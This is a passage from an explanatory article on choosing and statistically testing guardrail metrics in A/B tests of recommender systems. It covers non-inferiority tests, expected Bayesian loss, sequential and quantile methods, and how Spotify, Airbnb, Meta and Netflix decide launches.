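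| Returning users | People give up on the service | It responds slowly and may rise at first |
| Survey satisfaction | People regret what they clicked on | Those who answer may be unlike those who don't; answers cost money |
| Diversity | Recommendations become repetitive or narrow | A list of unrelated items scores well even if nobody wants them |
| Use of other parts of the product | The recommender takes activity from elsewhere | The company may want the shift, or people may be finding things sooner |
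| Effects on creators or sellers | Some lose their audience or income | Totals hide who lost; the same creators serve both test groups |

Even latency, which seems the simplest guardrail metric, can be hard to interpret. A one-line change that made links on MSN's home page open in a new tab appeared to slow the page by 8.32%. People in the control group returned to the home page with the "back" button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory, while people in the treatment group still had the page open. The treatment group therefore had 7.8% fewer page loads, and because the missing loads were mostly fast, the remaining ones were slower on average.

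Creators and sellers are the hardest groups to protect with an ordinary A/B test. If a new recommender leads some video makers to post less, viewers in both the treatment and control groups have fewer of their videos to watch, so the comparison misses the loss. This is interference, in which one user's treatment affects other people's outcomes. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) proposes a method for two-sided platforms, such as those with buyers and sellers. The method calculates a limit on the error that interference could cause and subtracts it before judging whether an option is safe.

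### Shared guardrails and the cost of adding more

If every team chooses its own guardrails, some will leave out inconvenient ones. Spotify therefore divides its app into "Surfaces", such as search or the mobile home screen, and requires the same metrics for every experiment on a Surface. According to Rydberg, Spotify combines company-wide guardrails, such as app stability, with guardrails for the part of the product being tested. Shared metrics also make it easier to notice when one team's experiment disturbs another's. Spotify's *What is an Experiment Coordination?* reports that 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in 2025. Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, a post from September 2025, gives the same figures for "last year", so they may belong to 2024.

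Each added guardrail might catch a problem, but it also adds a chance of a false alarm. Spotify notes that a test with more guardrails needs more users to keep its power to detect harm on every one. One noisy guardrail can obscure an otherwise clear result. *Beyond Winning* counts a neutral experiment as informative only if it had enough users for all of its metrics.

The harm from having too few guardrails is harder to see, because nobody measures it. Airbnb's experience gives some idea of the drawbacks of having too few or too many. InfoQ reports that Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month and that the company stopped about five of them after review. Without guardrails, some of those five would probably have launched. The other twenty or so took up reviewers' time and were delayed before the company let them continue. Spotify's figure of 42% of experiments rolled back includes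 experiments in which the success metric merely failed to improve, so it doesn't show how often guardrails caught harmful changes.

A missed harm can reach every user and last for years, while a false alarm usually leads to a review or a longer test. This is a reason to list many possible harms, but not to set a guardrail for each one. *AgentX* limits each experiment to the guardrails of its own area plus a few shared measures of stability, which seems a reasonable compromise. Other metrics can serve as diagnostics, which can prompt an investigation but not block a launch. Sending guardrail breaches to a reviewer also makes false alarms less disruptive, though it gives the team another chance to explain away a real harm.

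Rydberg's rule of thumb is that a guardrail is too sensitive if it triggers on every experiment, and measures the wrong thing if it never triggers. The second part is too strict for rare disasters, because a guardrail for crashes may go a year without triggering and still be worth keeping.

### A metric plan for a video recommender

A hypothetical video service wants to change its Up Next list, which appears beside each video. The new recommender gives more weight to the probability that the viewer will finish a video. The team expects viewers to finish at least 1% more videos from the list. It plans a 28-day test with a million users in each group.

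The team thinks viewers could be worse off if the list fills with short, trivial videos or if the larger model slows the page. Makers of long videos could be worse off because viewers finish those videos less often.

| Metric | Role | Population | Days | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users in each group | Data quality | Everyone in the test | Daily | Investigate a gap with a probability below 0.1% |
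| Videos finished from Up Next, per user | Goal | Everyone in the test | 1–28 | Must rise significantly |
| Total viewing time per user | Guardrail | Everyone in the test | 8–28 | 0.5% fall |
| Page loading time | Guardrail | First video page of each visit | 1–28 | 20-millisecond rise |
| Hides and complaints per user | Guardrail | Everyone in the test | 1–28 | 3% rise |
| Share of users who return in week four | Guardrail | Everyone in the test | 22–28 | 0.3-point fall from 60% |
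| Share of viewers who call a video worth their time | Guardrail | 20,000 survey answers per group | 15–28 | 2-point fall from 70% |
| Viewing time for makers of long videos | Guardrail | Views by each test group | 8–28 | 3% fall |
| Length and range of topics of recommended videos | Diagnostic | All Up Next lists | 1–28 | None |

People enter the test when they first open a video. Up Next appears only beside videos, so the new list can't affect who enters. The two recommenders train on separate data because, according to Microsoft, a shared model can pass the treatment's improvements on to the control group.

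The team checks each guardrail's sensitivity before starting the test. The standard error is about 0.07 percentage points for returning users, far smaller than the 0.3-point limit, and about 0.46 points for the survey, which is small enough for a 2-point limit. With only 2,000 answers per group, the survey's standard error would be about 1.4 points, so the team would have to collect more answers or drop the survey as a guardrail.

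Diversity is only a diagnostic in this plan, because the team has no particular reason to expect narrower lists and already has six guardrails. If the team tested each guardrail for harm at the 5% level and the tests were independent, a harmless change would trigger at least one guardrail about 26% of the time.

The head of viewer experience, who doesn't manage the recommender team, rules on any breach within three working days. The head of creator partnerships rules on the limit for long videos. Either can stop the test early for serious harm, but nobody can declare success before day 28.

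The team also writes down how it will check for the most likely false success. If people finish 4% more videos while the average recommended video becomes 30% shorter, the gain may only be due to recommending videos that take less time to finish. The team will then compare videos of similar length and count the gain only if viewers finish more of those too.

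## Testing whether a guardrail metric got worse

Suppose a music service tests a new recommender on 100,000 users, with another 100,000 in the control group. One guardrail is the share of users who return the following week, and the team has agreed in advance to accept a fall of at most 0.4 percentage points. In the treatment group 39.8% of users return, compared with 40.0% in the control group, a fall of 0.2 points. This result passes some common tests and fails others.

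The standard error depends on the two shares and the number of users:

s = √(0.400 × 0.600 / 100,000 + 0.398 × 0.602 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to +0.23 points, so it includes falls larger than the 0.4 points the team was willing to accept. Because the interval also includes zero, the team could report "no significant change" and launch despite this risk.

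### Why "no significant change" is a poor test

Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta (2026) report in *Neutral Is Not Free* that most experimentation platforms still use this rule for "neutral launches", which are changes such as software migrations that should save money or effort without affecting users. They object that the rule treats a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm.

The rule is also easiest to pass when the experiment is noisy, because a larger standard error widens the interval and makes it more likely to include zero. With only 10,000 users per group, the standard error would be 0.69 points, and even an observed fall of 1.3 points would count as "no significant change". With ten million per group, a fall of 0.05 points would be significant, though hardly anyone would care about it. A team that wants its change to pass therefore has a reason to run a small test.

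### The inferiority test

Let δ be the true effect, m the estimated effect and s its standard error. An inferiority test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the change does no harm (δ ≥ 0).

In a large experiment, m varies around δ in a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the change has no effect, m falls below −1.645s in 5% of experiments, and less often if the change helps. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore reports harm when:

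m < −1.645s

In the example, the limit is −0.36 points. The observed change of −0.2 points is above that limit (p = 0.18), so the drop is not statistically significant.

The 5% significance level limits false alarms among harmless changes, but not how many harmful changes the test misses. If the new recommender really lowered the return rate by 0.4 points, a test of this size would miss the harm 43% of the time.

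More than 5% of alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is 5%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, explain that the share of significant results that are false also depends on power and on how common real effects are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 changes lower the return rate by 0.4 points and the other 900 have no effect. With 100,000 users per group, the team would get about 57 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 44% of its alarms would be false. It would also miss about 43 harmful changes.

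Inferiority tests are still a reasonable place to start, since they need no margin and don't increase the planned number of users. Schultzberg says that Spotify teams commonly begin with them and that almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin M (δ ≤ −M), and the change passes only if the data contradict this. If the true loss is exactly M, the estimate exceeds −M + 1.645s in 5% of experiments. The change therefore passes when:

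m − 1.645s > −M

The left side is the one-sided 95% lower bound, the lowest effect still reasonably compatible with the data. In the example it is −0.2 − 1.645 × 0.22, or about −0.56 points. That is below −0.4, so the team has not shown non-inferiority. It hasn't shown harm either, and the test was too small to tell which is true.

Spotify describes missing a real loss as the main risk for a guardrail. In a non-inferiority test, the team sets the probability of that error directly, whereas in an inferiority test the probability depends on the number of users. The table compares the two tests for the return-rate guardrail.

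| Users per group | Inferiority test misses a real 0.4-point loss | Non-inferiority test passes a real 0.4-point loss | Non-inferiority test passes a change with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 43% | 5% | 57% |
| 185,500 | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | Under 0.01% | 5% | Over 99.99% |

A harmful change is more likely to pass an inferiority test when the experiment is small. With a non-inferiority test, a small experiment instead makes a harmless change more likely to fail, which gives the team a reason to collect enough data.

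A change can be both inferior and non-inferior. If the service had 400,000 users per group and still observed a fall of 0.2 points, it would have significant evidence both that there was a loss and that the loss was below 0.4 points. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* describes Spotify's extra check of every guardrail for deterioration, which can therefore show a team that its margin was too generous.

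### How many users the test needs

Teams usually want 80% power, meaning that a change with no effect would pass in 80% of tests. When the true effect is zero, the estimate is above −0.842s in 80% of experiments. The estimate must also be above −M + 1.645s for the change to pass. Setting the two limits equal gives the largest standard error the team can afford:

s = M / (1.645 + 0.842) = M / 2.487

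For a margin of 0.4 points, that is 0.16 points. With n users per group and a return rate p that is about the same in both, s² is 2p(1 − p)/n, so:

n = 2p(1 − p) × 2.487² / M² = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 2.487² / 0.004² ≈ 185,500

The service had 100,000 users per group, so a harmless recommender had only a 57% chance of passing. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin to 0.2 points would quadruple the requirement to about 742,000 users per group.

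The required sample size also depends on the assumption of no true change. If the team expects the recommender to lower the metric by 0.1 points, which it considers acceptable, the estimate will centre on −0.1, only 0.3 points above the limit. The test then needs about 330,000 users per group, and more if there are several guardrails.

Alcain and colleagues say that teams often give up on non-inferiority tests because the margins tend to be much smaller than the gains they look for on goal metrics. These teams instead check whether the interval includes zero. But an interval can include zero because there is too little data, which is a reason to be less confident that a change is safe.

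### Justifying the margin

Medical researchers have used non-inferiority tests for decades, usually for treatments with some advantage other than effectiveness. *baymedr* (2019), which introduces software for such tests, gives the examples of a drug that has fewer side effects, costs less or is easier to take. The margin is the largest loss of effectiveness that would be acceptable in exchange for this advantage. According to *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018), researchers set the margin before the trial, using past data and doctors' experience.

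A recommender team can reason similarly. If the music service has ten million users, a fall of 0.4 percentage points means 40,000 fewer people returning in a week. Someone responsible for retention can weigh that against the new recommender's expected benefit, such as more listening or lower computing costs. Past experiments also show how large a fall the company has accepted and whether it regretted it. A margin that is acceptable for one launch may be too large for a company that launches fifty changes a year, because small losses can add up.

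The team also needs to decide what margin to use if the control group's rate differs from what it expected, since a fall of 0.4 points is a 4% relative loss from a rate of 10% but a 1% loss from a rate of 40%. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (2019) recommends choosing a margin in advance for every possible control rate. A simple way to do this is to set a relative margin, such as 1% of the observed control rate.

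The number of available users is a poor basis for choosing a margin. In the example, the team could pass the test by widening the margin to 0.6 points after seeing the lower bound of −0.56, but it would have learned nothing new about the recommender.

InfoQ describes three checks in Airbnb's guardrail system. The first flags an experiment if the observed fall is larger than a threshold t. The second requires a standard error below a set fraction of t, for example 0.8t. The third, for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, flags any statistically significant fall. Airbnb can raise t for experiments that cover a smaller share of its users, so that they don't have to run much longer than others. This makes sense if the change will only ever reach those users, since the total loss would be smaller, but it makes less sense if Airbnb will later release the change to everyone.

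These checks are weaker than a non-inferiority test with margin t. A change whose true loss is t has about an even chance of passing the first check, however large the experiment. The checks also allow a standard error of 0.8t, about twice the maximum for a non-inferiority test with 80% power, so they need only about a quarter as many users. The music service would pass all three checks with t set at 0.4 points.

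### Expected Bayesian loss

Alcain and colleagues proposed a different measure, expected Bayesian loss, in October 2026. It estimates how much of the metric the company should expect to lose by launching. A gain counts as zero loss, so possible gains can't cancel out possible harm.

The calculation treats the true effect as uncertain, with a bell curve centred on the estimate m and a standard deviation of s. This follows from a "flat prior", which means assuming before the experiment that every size of effect is equally plausible. The true effect can then be written as m + sz, where z follows a standard bell curve. The change does harm when z is below −m/s, and the average of −(m + sz) over that region, counting all other cases as zero, is:

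expected loss = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. In the example, m/s is about −0.91, so:

expected loss = 0.219 × 0.263 + 0.2 × 0.819 ≈ 0.22 points

The expected loss is the probability of harm, 82%, times the average loss if there is harm, 0.27 points, which comes to about 0.22 points. Relative to the control rate of 40%, that is a loss of 0.55%, or 55 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Alcain and colleagues would block a launch with an expected loss above 100 basis points and send one between 30 and 100 to reviewers, so this recommender goes to review.

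Unlike the rule about zero, this measure makes a launch harder when the estimate is noisy. With 4,000 users per group and no observed change, the expected loss would be about 109 basis points, enough to block the launch. With 100,000 users per group, it would be 22, and the launch would go ahead.

The evidence for the thresholds is limited. Alcain and colleagues compared them with 17 past decisions by an expert committee, which had launched 14 changes and blocked three. A block threshold of 100 basis points reproduced all 17 decisions, but the researchers had chosen it using those same decisions. In a leave-one-out check, which predicts each decision using a threshold set on the other 16, they correctly predicted all 14 launches but only two of the three blocks.

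A rule that launched everything would also have predicted all 14 launches, so the evidence that expected loss catches harmful changes comes from the other three experiments. It caught two of them, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The committee's decisions also don't prove which changes were harmful, since nobody knows the true effects. The 17 experiments had such similar standard errors that blocking changes with more than an 80% probability of harm did equally well. The study therefore couldn't test the main advantage of expected loss, which is how it handles noisy experiments.

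A company would need to set its own thresholds, because a 1% loss may be trivial for one metric and disastrous for another. It would also need to take the reviews seriously, because the rule is much weaker than a non-inferiority test if reviewers approve most of what they see. If the music service's recommender really lowered the guardrail metric by 0.4 points, Meta's thresholds would block it about half the time, send it to review about 43% of the time and launch it directly about 6% of the time.

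The result also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the service knows from many past launches that true effects on the return rate centre on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Combining this prior with an observed fall of 0.2 points gives an expected loss of about 0.14 points, and the service would launch without review. That may be the better decision if the new recommender resembles the past launches, but it could be a serious mistake if the recommender is a new kind of system. Alcain and colleagues note that such a prior reduces false blocks but also means that the service needs stronger evidence to block a harmful change.

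*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) traces the use of expected loss in A/B testing to a 2015 paper by Stucchio, which used it to decide when to stop a test. With a flat prior, about half of all changes with no effect win under that rule. This is a serious problem for a goal metric, but less so for a guardrail, where the company wants changes with no effect to pass. Spotify points out that the stopping rule is optimal only if launching a useless change costs almost nothing. A recommender that is expensive to maintain therefore still needs evidence of a benefit.

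The rules disagree about the example as follows.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No significant change | Interval from −0.63 to +0.23 includes zero | Pass |
| Inferiority test | −0.20 is above −0.36 | No harm found |
| Airbnb's checks, t = 0.4 | Fall of 0.20 is below 0.40; standard error of 0.22 is below 0.32; fall isn't significant | Pass |
| Non-inferiority test | Lower bound of −0.56 is below −0.40 | Not shown |
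| Probability of harm | 82% is above 80% | Block |
| Expected Bayesian loss | 55 basis points is between 30 and 100 | Review |

With a flat prior, the 82% is just one minus the inferiority test's p-value of 0.18, so it is no stronger evidence than that test provided. When the team set its margin, it was asking whether any decline in the metric was smaller than that margin. The non-inferiority test checks this, and the sensible response to its result is to collect more data.

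### Looking at the data more than once

Collecting more data and testing again gives a harmful recommender a second chance to pass. If the true loss is exactly 0.4 points and the team repeats the non-inferiority test after doubling the number of users, the probability of passing at least once rises from 5% to about 8%. Repeating inferiority tests likewise produces more false alarms, but teams have good reason to repeat them because they want to stop a harmful experiment early.

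Sequential tests allow repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. The two main kinds are group sequential tests, which spread the permitted 5% false alarm rate over a planned number of users, and always-valid tests, which let the team look at any time and continue for as long as it likes. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares them in simulations with 14 looks at the data. For one size of effect, group sequential tests had 90% to 93% power when the planned number of users was correct, and always-valid tests had 67% to 72%. Dividing the 5% by the number of looks gave 75% power. But when experiments collected twice as many users as planned, the false alarm rate of group sequential tests rose to about 7%.

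*YEAST* (2024) describes a simple test for stopping harmful changes early. It tracks the running difference between the groups and raises an alarm if that difference crosses a fixed line before the test's planned end. If the change has no effect, a running difference that reaches the line is about equally likely to finish above or below it, so the probability of ever crossing is about twice the probability of finishing beyond the line. To keep false alarms at 5%, the team puts the line at 1.96 standard errors, where only 2.5% of tests of harmless changes would finish beyond it. The music service would raise an alarm if the treatment group ever fell about 430 returning users behind, compared with 360 for a single test at the end.

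Some failures are obvious enough to detect within seconds. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix tests new app versions on a small group of users. When a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, the sequential test detected it in about 11 seconds. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. At Airbnb, an automatic system monitors experiments closely for their first 24 hours and shuts one down if a metric falls by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less (Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*). That limit is useful against bugs, but it is too loose to detect the loss of 0.4 points in the example.

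Slow harms need a longer test, and extra days may add less information than they seem to. The same users come back each day, so their behaviour on Tuesday partly repeats Monday's. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, correct for this by calculating how many independent days the data are worth:

effective days = t² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs of days)

The sum includes each day's correlation of 1 with itself and counts each pair of different days twice. If every pair of days had a correlation of 0.3, 7 days of data would provide as much information as 2.5 independent days, and 14 days would provide only as much as 2.9. A team that ignored the correlation would greatly overestimate the precision of its estimates. Metrics that accumulate for each user, such as total listening since joining the test, cause a related problem. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential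 Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that even standard sequential tests can produce too many false positives with them.

Perini and colleagues' method checks the goal metric every day from day five and stops the experiment when eventual success looks either very likely or very unlikely. When they tried it on about 2,000 experiments at Meta, the average experiment took 8 days instead of 14.

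Stopping a test early can conflict with guardrails. Perini and colleagues observe that people often keep a test running after a signal to stop, partly to let guardrail metrics settle. If the signal was to abandon the change, continuing gives the change extra chances to succeed, which undermines the limit on false positives. If the signal was to launch, continuing doesn't increase false positives but loses the time that stopping early would have saved. Perini and colleagues want an automated agent to enforce the signal unless a planned data-quality check fails.

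That would keep the goal metric's result statistically valid, but it could end a test before a slow guardrail, such as sessions per user, has had time to change. A better plan would set a minimum test length based on the guardrails and allow earlier stops only for harm. The simulations in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* similarly check for deterioration ten times but test for non-inferiority only once, at the end.

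### Guardrails for the slowest requests

Average loading time can be the wrong thing to test. *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) compares two imaginary websites. One loads every page in half a second, while the other loads 90% of pages instantly and takes five seconds to load the rest. Both average half a second, but the site with the five-second waits would feel slow.

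Companies therefore often use percentiles. The 90th percentile is the time within which 90% of pages load, so it rises when the slowest tenth get slower. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) lists the 75th, 95th and 99th as common choices for web performance. A recommender can make such a percentile worse while barely changing the average, for example if a larger model is slow only for users with long histories.

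The non-inferiority test works as before, with m as the change in the percentile and M as the tolerated slowdown, but the standard error is hard to estimate. One person may load hundreds of pages, and if that person has a slow phone, most of those loads will be slow. Treating every page load as independent therefore underestimates the standard error. At LinkedIn, Liu and colleagues found that the estimate was typically 74% too small, which would raise a test's false positive rate from the intended 5% to 61%.

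Their solution starts with the share of page loads faster than the observed percentile. They calculate the standard error of that share by comparing users instead of individual page loads, then convert it into time:

standard error of the percentile = standard error of the share / density of page loads near the percentile

Suppose the 90th percentile of page load time is 3 seconds, and the share of loads faster than that has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If 2% of loads fall within a 100-millisecond range around 3 seconds, each millisecond contains about 0.02% of loads, so the standard error of the percentile is about 0.1 / 0.02, or 5 milliseconds. Very slow loads are more spread out, so each millisecond contains fewer of them and the standard error is larger. A guardrail on the 99th percentile may therefore need many more users than one on the 90th.

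On 242 real experiments, Liu and colleagues compared the method with the bootstrap, a reliable but slow technique that repeatedly resamples users. The two methods' standard errors differed by more than 5% in only about 2% of cases, and the new method was over 500 times faster. However, it requires an estimate of the density, which can be hard to get right. *CONQ* (2020), from the company behind Snapchat, gives an example in which the p-value changed with a setting used in that estimate, and proposes a method that avoids the estimate.

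Netflix tested the whole distribution of PlayDelay, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. Lindon and colleagues argue that an extra delay matters more to people who already wait a long time, so an average can miss the harm. For every possible delay, their test compares the share of videos that start within it. In one case it detected a slower app after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, and the 75th percentile by between 51 and 635 milliseconds.

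The test can also stop once it shows that the two distributions differ by less than a tolerance, much like a non-inferiority test. If the team tolerates a difference of two percentage points in the share of videos that start within any given time, a single test at the 5% level needs about 88,000 starts per group, and a sequential one needs more. The tolerance limits the share of slow starts, but not how slow they are. If 1% of videos took a minute to start instead of three seconds, the difference in shares would never exceed one point, and the app could pass. A team worried about such delays should add a separate guardrail, such as the share of videos that take more than ten seconds to start.

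## Deciding on a launch when metrics disagree

A test of a new recommender gives a result for each metric, but the company has to make one decision. Without an agreed way to combine the results, two teams with the same numbers may decide differently. Spotify lacked a common approach until about 2019. Its engineers then studied how teams used their metrics and in early 2020 built a decision rule into the company's experimentation software, according to the blog version of *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*.

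### Spotify's launch rule

The rule uses four kinds of metric. The examples below are for a change that should increase music listening.

| Kind of metric | Example | Condition for a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one success metric rises significantly |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test |
| Deterioration | Share of users who have a crash, plus all success and guardrail metrics | None gets significantly worse |
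| Quality | Number of users in each group | No test finds a fault in the experiment |

Spotify's software recommends a launch only if all four conditions hold. If people listen to 3% more music but the test can't rule out a large fall in podcast listening, the software doesn't recommend a launch.

A team that is seriously worried about crashes should make them a guardrail and set a non-inferiority margin, because having too little data makes a deterioration test easier to pass but a non-inferiority test harder.

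### Correcting for several metrics

Guardrails that must all pass don't need the stricter significance level that analysts usually apply to each metric when they test many. Suppose a change lowers a music service's return rate by exactly the allowed margin, so that it passes the non-inferiority test 5% of the time. Adding four more guardrails can't raise its chance of passing them all above 5%, because it must still pass the return-rate test. Success metrics do need the stricter level, because a significant rise in any one of them is enough to count as a success, and each extra metric adds another chance of a false positive.

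Using several guardrails reduces power because each one gives a harmless change another chance to fail. If five guardrails are independent and each has 80% power, a harmless change passes all five in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of tests. If the success metric also has 80% power, a change that achieves its planned gain and does no harm is launched 26% of the time.

Dividing the 5% significance level among all six metrics would not solve this. The team would need about 69% more users to keep 80% power on each metric, and all five guardrails would still pass together only 33% of the time.

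In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg work out the correction that the rule does need. Let S be the number of success metrics and G the number of guardrails. Let α be the accepted probability of a false positive for the whole decision, and β the accepted probability of missing a good change. For the success and guardrail conditions alone, the team should use:

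- significance level for each success metric = α / S
- significance level for each guardrail = α
- power for each success metric and guardrail = 1 − β / (G + 1)

The divisor is G + 1 because a good change can fail on any of the G guardrails or by showing no significant rise in a success metric. If each of these failures has a probability of at most β / (G + 1), the chance of at least one is no more than β, however the metrics are correlated. A software migration with no success metric can fail only on its guardrails, so each guardrail test needs a power of 1 − β / G.

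The table applies this to a return-rate guardrail with a control rate of 40% and a margin of 0.4 percentage points, when the decision needs 80% power. On its own, that guardrail would need about 185,500 users per group.

| Guardrails | All pass if each has 80% power | Corrected power for each metric | Users per group for the return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90.0% | 257,000 |
| 2 | 64% | 93.3% | 297,000 |
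| 5 | 33% | 96.7% | 363,000 |
| 10 | 11% | 98.2% | 419,000 |

Going from five guardrails to ten requires only about 15% more users, provided the new ones are no harder to measure than the return rate. A noisy guardrail with a tight margin could require a much larger increase, because the metric that needs the most users determines the size of the whole test.

The correction is nearly exact for independent metrics but requires more users than necessary when metrics are correlated. More efficient methods exist, but Spotify prefers one that gives each metric an ordinary confidence interval that teams can understand.

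Deterioration and quality tests can also block a good change through false alarms. With D extra deterioration metrics, Q quality tests and a total false alarm rate of α₋, the correction becomes:

- significance level for each deterioration or quality test = α₋ / (S + G + D + Q)
- power for each success metric and guardrail = 1 − (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1))

With one success metric, five guardrails, two extra deterioration metrics, two quality tests and an α₋ of 1%, each deterioration or quality test uses a 0.1% level, and the power required of the other tests rises only from 96.7% to 96.8%. The correction works only if α₋ is smaller than β. Otherwise, false alarms alone could block good changes as often as β allows, and no number of users would guarantee the planned power.

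In a very large experiment, a guardrail can pass its non-inferiority test and still show statistically significant harm. The software then recommends against a launch, even though the team had agreed to accept a loss of that size. The recommendation makes sense if the margin only allowed for uncertainty, but not if the team had decided that the benefit was worth the loss. People can overrule it, and Spotify acknowledges that the rule doesn't suit decisions that depend partly on factors outside the experiment.

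### What Spotify's 42% counts

Spotify often reports that it rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect harm. Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* puts the total at more than 10,000 experiments a year, which would mean at least 4,200 rollbacks. But the company's own pages disagree about what the figure means:

- Rydberg (2026), in *The Real ROI of Experimentation*, describes it as the share of experiments in which teams decide not to launch after guardrails detect problems.
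- Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes it as the share of "launched experiments" that teams roll back to prevent losses in secondary metrics, such as session length and retention.
- Spotify's page on multi-metric decisions infers that nearly half of the changes that improve their target metric also cause harm.
- Rydberg's article about the figure includes changes that either failed to improve their target metric or made something else worse.
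- Spotify's page on guardrail metrics also includes experiments in which the success metric didn't improve.

The last two are the most specific and they agree, so the 42% is probably the share of experiments in which Spotify dropped the change, either because it did harm or because it didn't help. The share dropped because of guardrail metrics is unknown.

Other figures from Spotify help to test these readings. In the two divisions that run about 80% of its experiments, 64% of experiments give a result clear enough to act on, including the roughly 12% that are wins. The other 52 percentage points are experiments that either detected harm or found no effect in a test large enough to detect one. Guardrails could therefore have caught harm in 42% of experiments, but then only about 10% would be clear results of no effect.

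The inference on the multi-metric page is much less plausible. It implies that 54% of all experiments improved their target metric (the 12% that won plus the 42% that also did harm), but at Microsoft only about a third did.

### Airbnb's checks and its reviewers

Airbnb's system sends an experiment to reviewers if the observed fall in a metric is at least a threshold t, if the standard error is at least a set fraction of t, such as 0.8t, or if an especially sensitive metric falls significantly.

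Suppose t is 1% and revenue falls by 0.5%. With a standard error of 0.3%, the experiment passes all three checks. If more data reduces the standard error to 0.2% and the estimate stays the same, the experiment fails the check for significant harm and goes to reviewers.

The higher thresholds that InfoQ describes for experiments with fewer users can allow much larger falls in a metric. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, so an experiment with 4% of users has five times the standard error of one with all of them. If the threshold for the full experiment is 1%, the smaller one would need a threshold of 5% to pass the power check in the same time, and a 4% fall would then pass the check on size.

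PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained*, a guide from an analytics software vendor, describes a conflict that Airbnb's system caught. A team stopped showing guests the house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but review ratings, one of the guardrails, fell, probably because some guests booked homes whose rules didn't suit them. The effect on bookings appears within minutes, but guests leave reviews only after their stay, so a short test could have measured the gain and missed most of the harm.

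Airbnb's system flags about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stop about five of them. The other 20 weren't necessarily false alarms, since reviewers may have accepted a real loss in return for a larger gain.

PostHog also reports that Airbnb runs thousands of experiments a month, which is hard to reconcile with only about 25 flags. If 2,000 harmless experiments finished each month and the system checked one metric in each for significant harm at the usual level, chance alone would produce about 50 flags. PostHog may be counting every experiment in progress, or Airbnb may apply the strictest check to only some of them. Either way, Airbnb's five stopped experiments a month and Spotify's 42% measure very different things, so comparing them doesn't reveal which company has the better guardrails.

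### A veto or a weighted sum

A veto blocks a launch when the loss on any one guardrail is too large, however much other metrics improve. A weighted sum converts gains and losses into a common unit and adds them up. The two methods disagree in the following invented example.

A music service tests two changes on so many users that it can ignore random error. The goal metric is listening time, and the guardrail is the share of users who return the following week, with a margin of 0.4 percentage points. The company estimates that 1% more listening is worth $2 million a year and that each 0.1-point drop in the return rate costs $1 million.

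| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Listening time | +4.0% | +0.5% |
| Return rate | −0.5 points | −0.3 points |
| Value of extra listening | +$8 million | +$1 million |
| Cost of lower return rate | −$5 million | −$3 million |
| Total | +$3 million | −$2 million |
| Decision with a veto | Block | Launch |
| Decision with a weighted sum | Launch | Block |

If the estimates are right, the veto leads to the wrong decision in both cases, because it leaves out what the company gains in exchange for the loss and counts a loss just inside the margin as no loss. Spotify's rule would block both changes, because with this much data the 0.3-point fall would count as significant harm.

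A weighted sum also needs only one test, so it avoids the power correction for several guardrails. That test needs the standard error of the whole sum, which depends on how the metrics are correlated. If users who return more often also listen more, random errors in the two metrics will tend to push the sum in the same direction.

The main argument for a veto is that the weights may be wrong. If a fall of 0.1 points in the return rate costs $1.6 million, change A only breaks even, and if it costs $2 million, change A loses $2 million a year. The company can measure extra listening during the test, but it may take years to learn what a lost user was worth. To set a veto, it only has to choose the largest fall in the return rate it will accept.

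A company may also refuse to trade away some things, such as users' safety or compliance with the law. Summing metrics can hide losses to one group, because gains for listeners can cancel out losses for musicians. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg add in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that developing a single criterion usually requires long research and broad agreement within a company, and that a large company's businesses may be too different to share one.

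The two methods can be combined. Alcain and colleagues, who judge launches by expected Bayesian loss, would base the decision on the worst single metric for non-negotiable guardrails, such as server errors. For other metrics, they would add up the losses using weights the company has set explicitly. The system in *AgentX* also uses a combined score, but it blocks changes that do severe harm and sends those that do moderate harm to reviewers.

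The music service could likewise reject any change with a negative total, send any change that lowers the return rate by more than 0.4 points to reviewers, and block any that lowers it by more than 1 point. It would then reject change B and review change A. The reviewers could focus on whether $1 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of each 0.1-point fall, since the decision depends on it.

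### Changing the treatment

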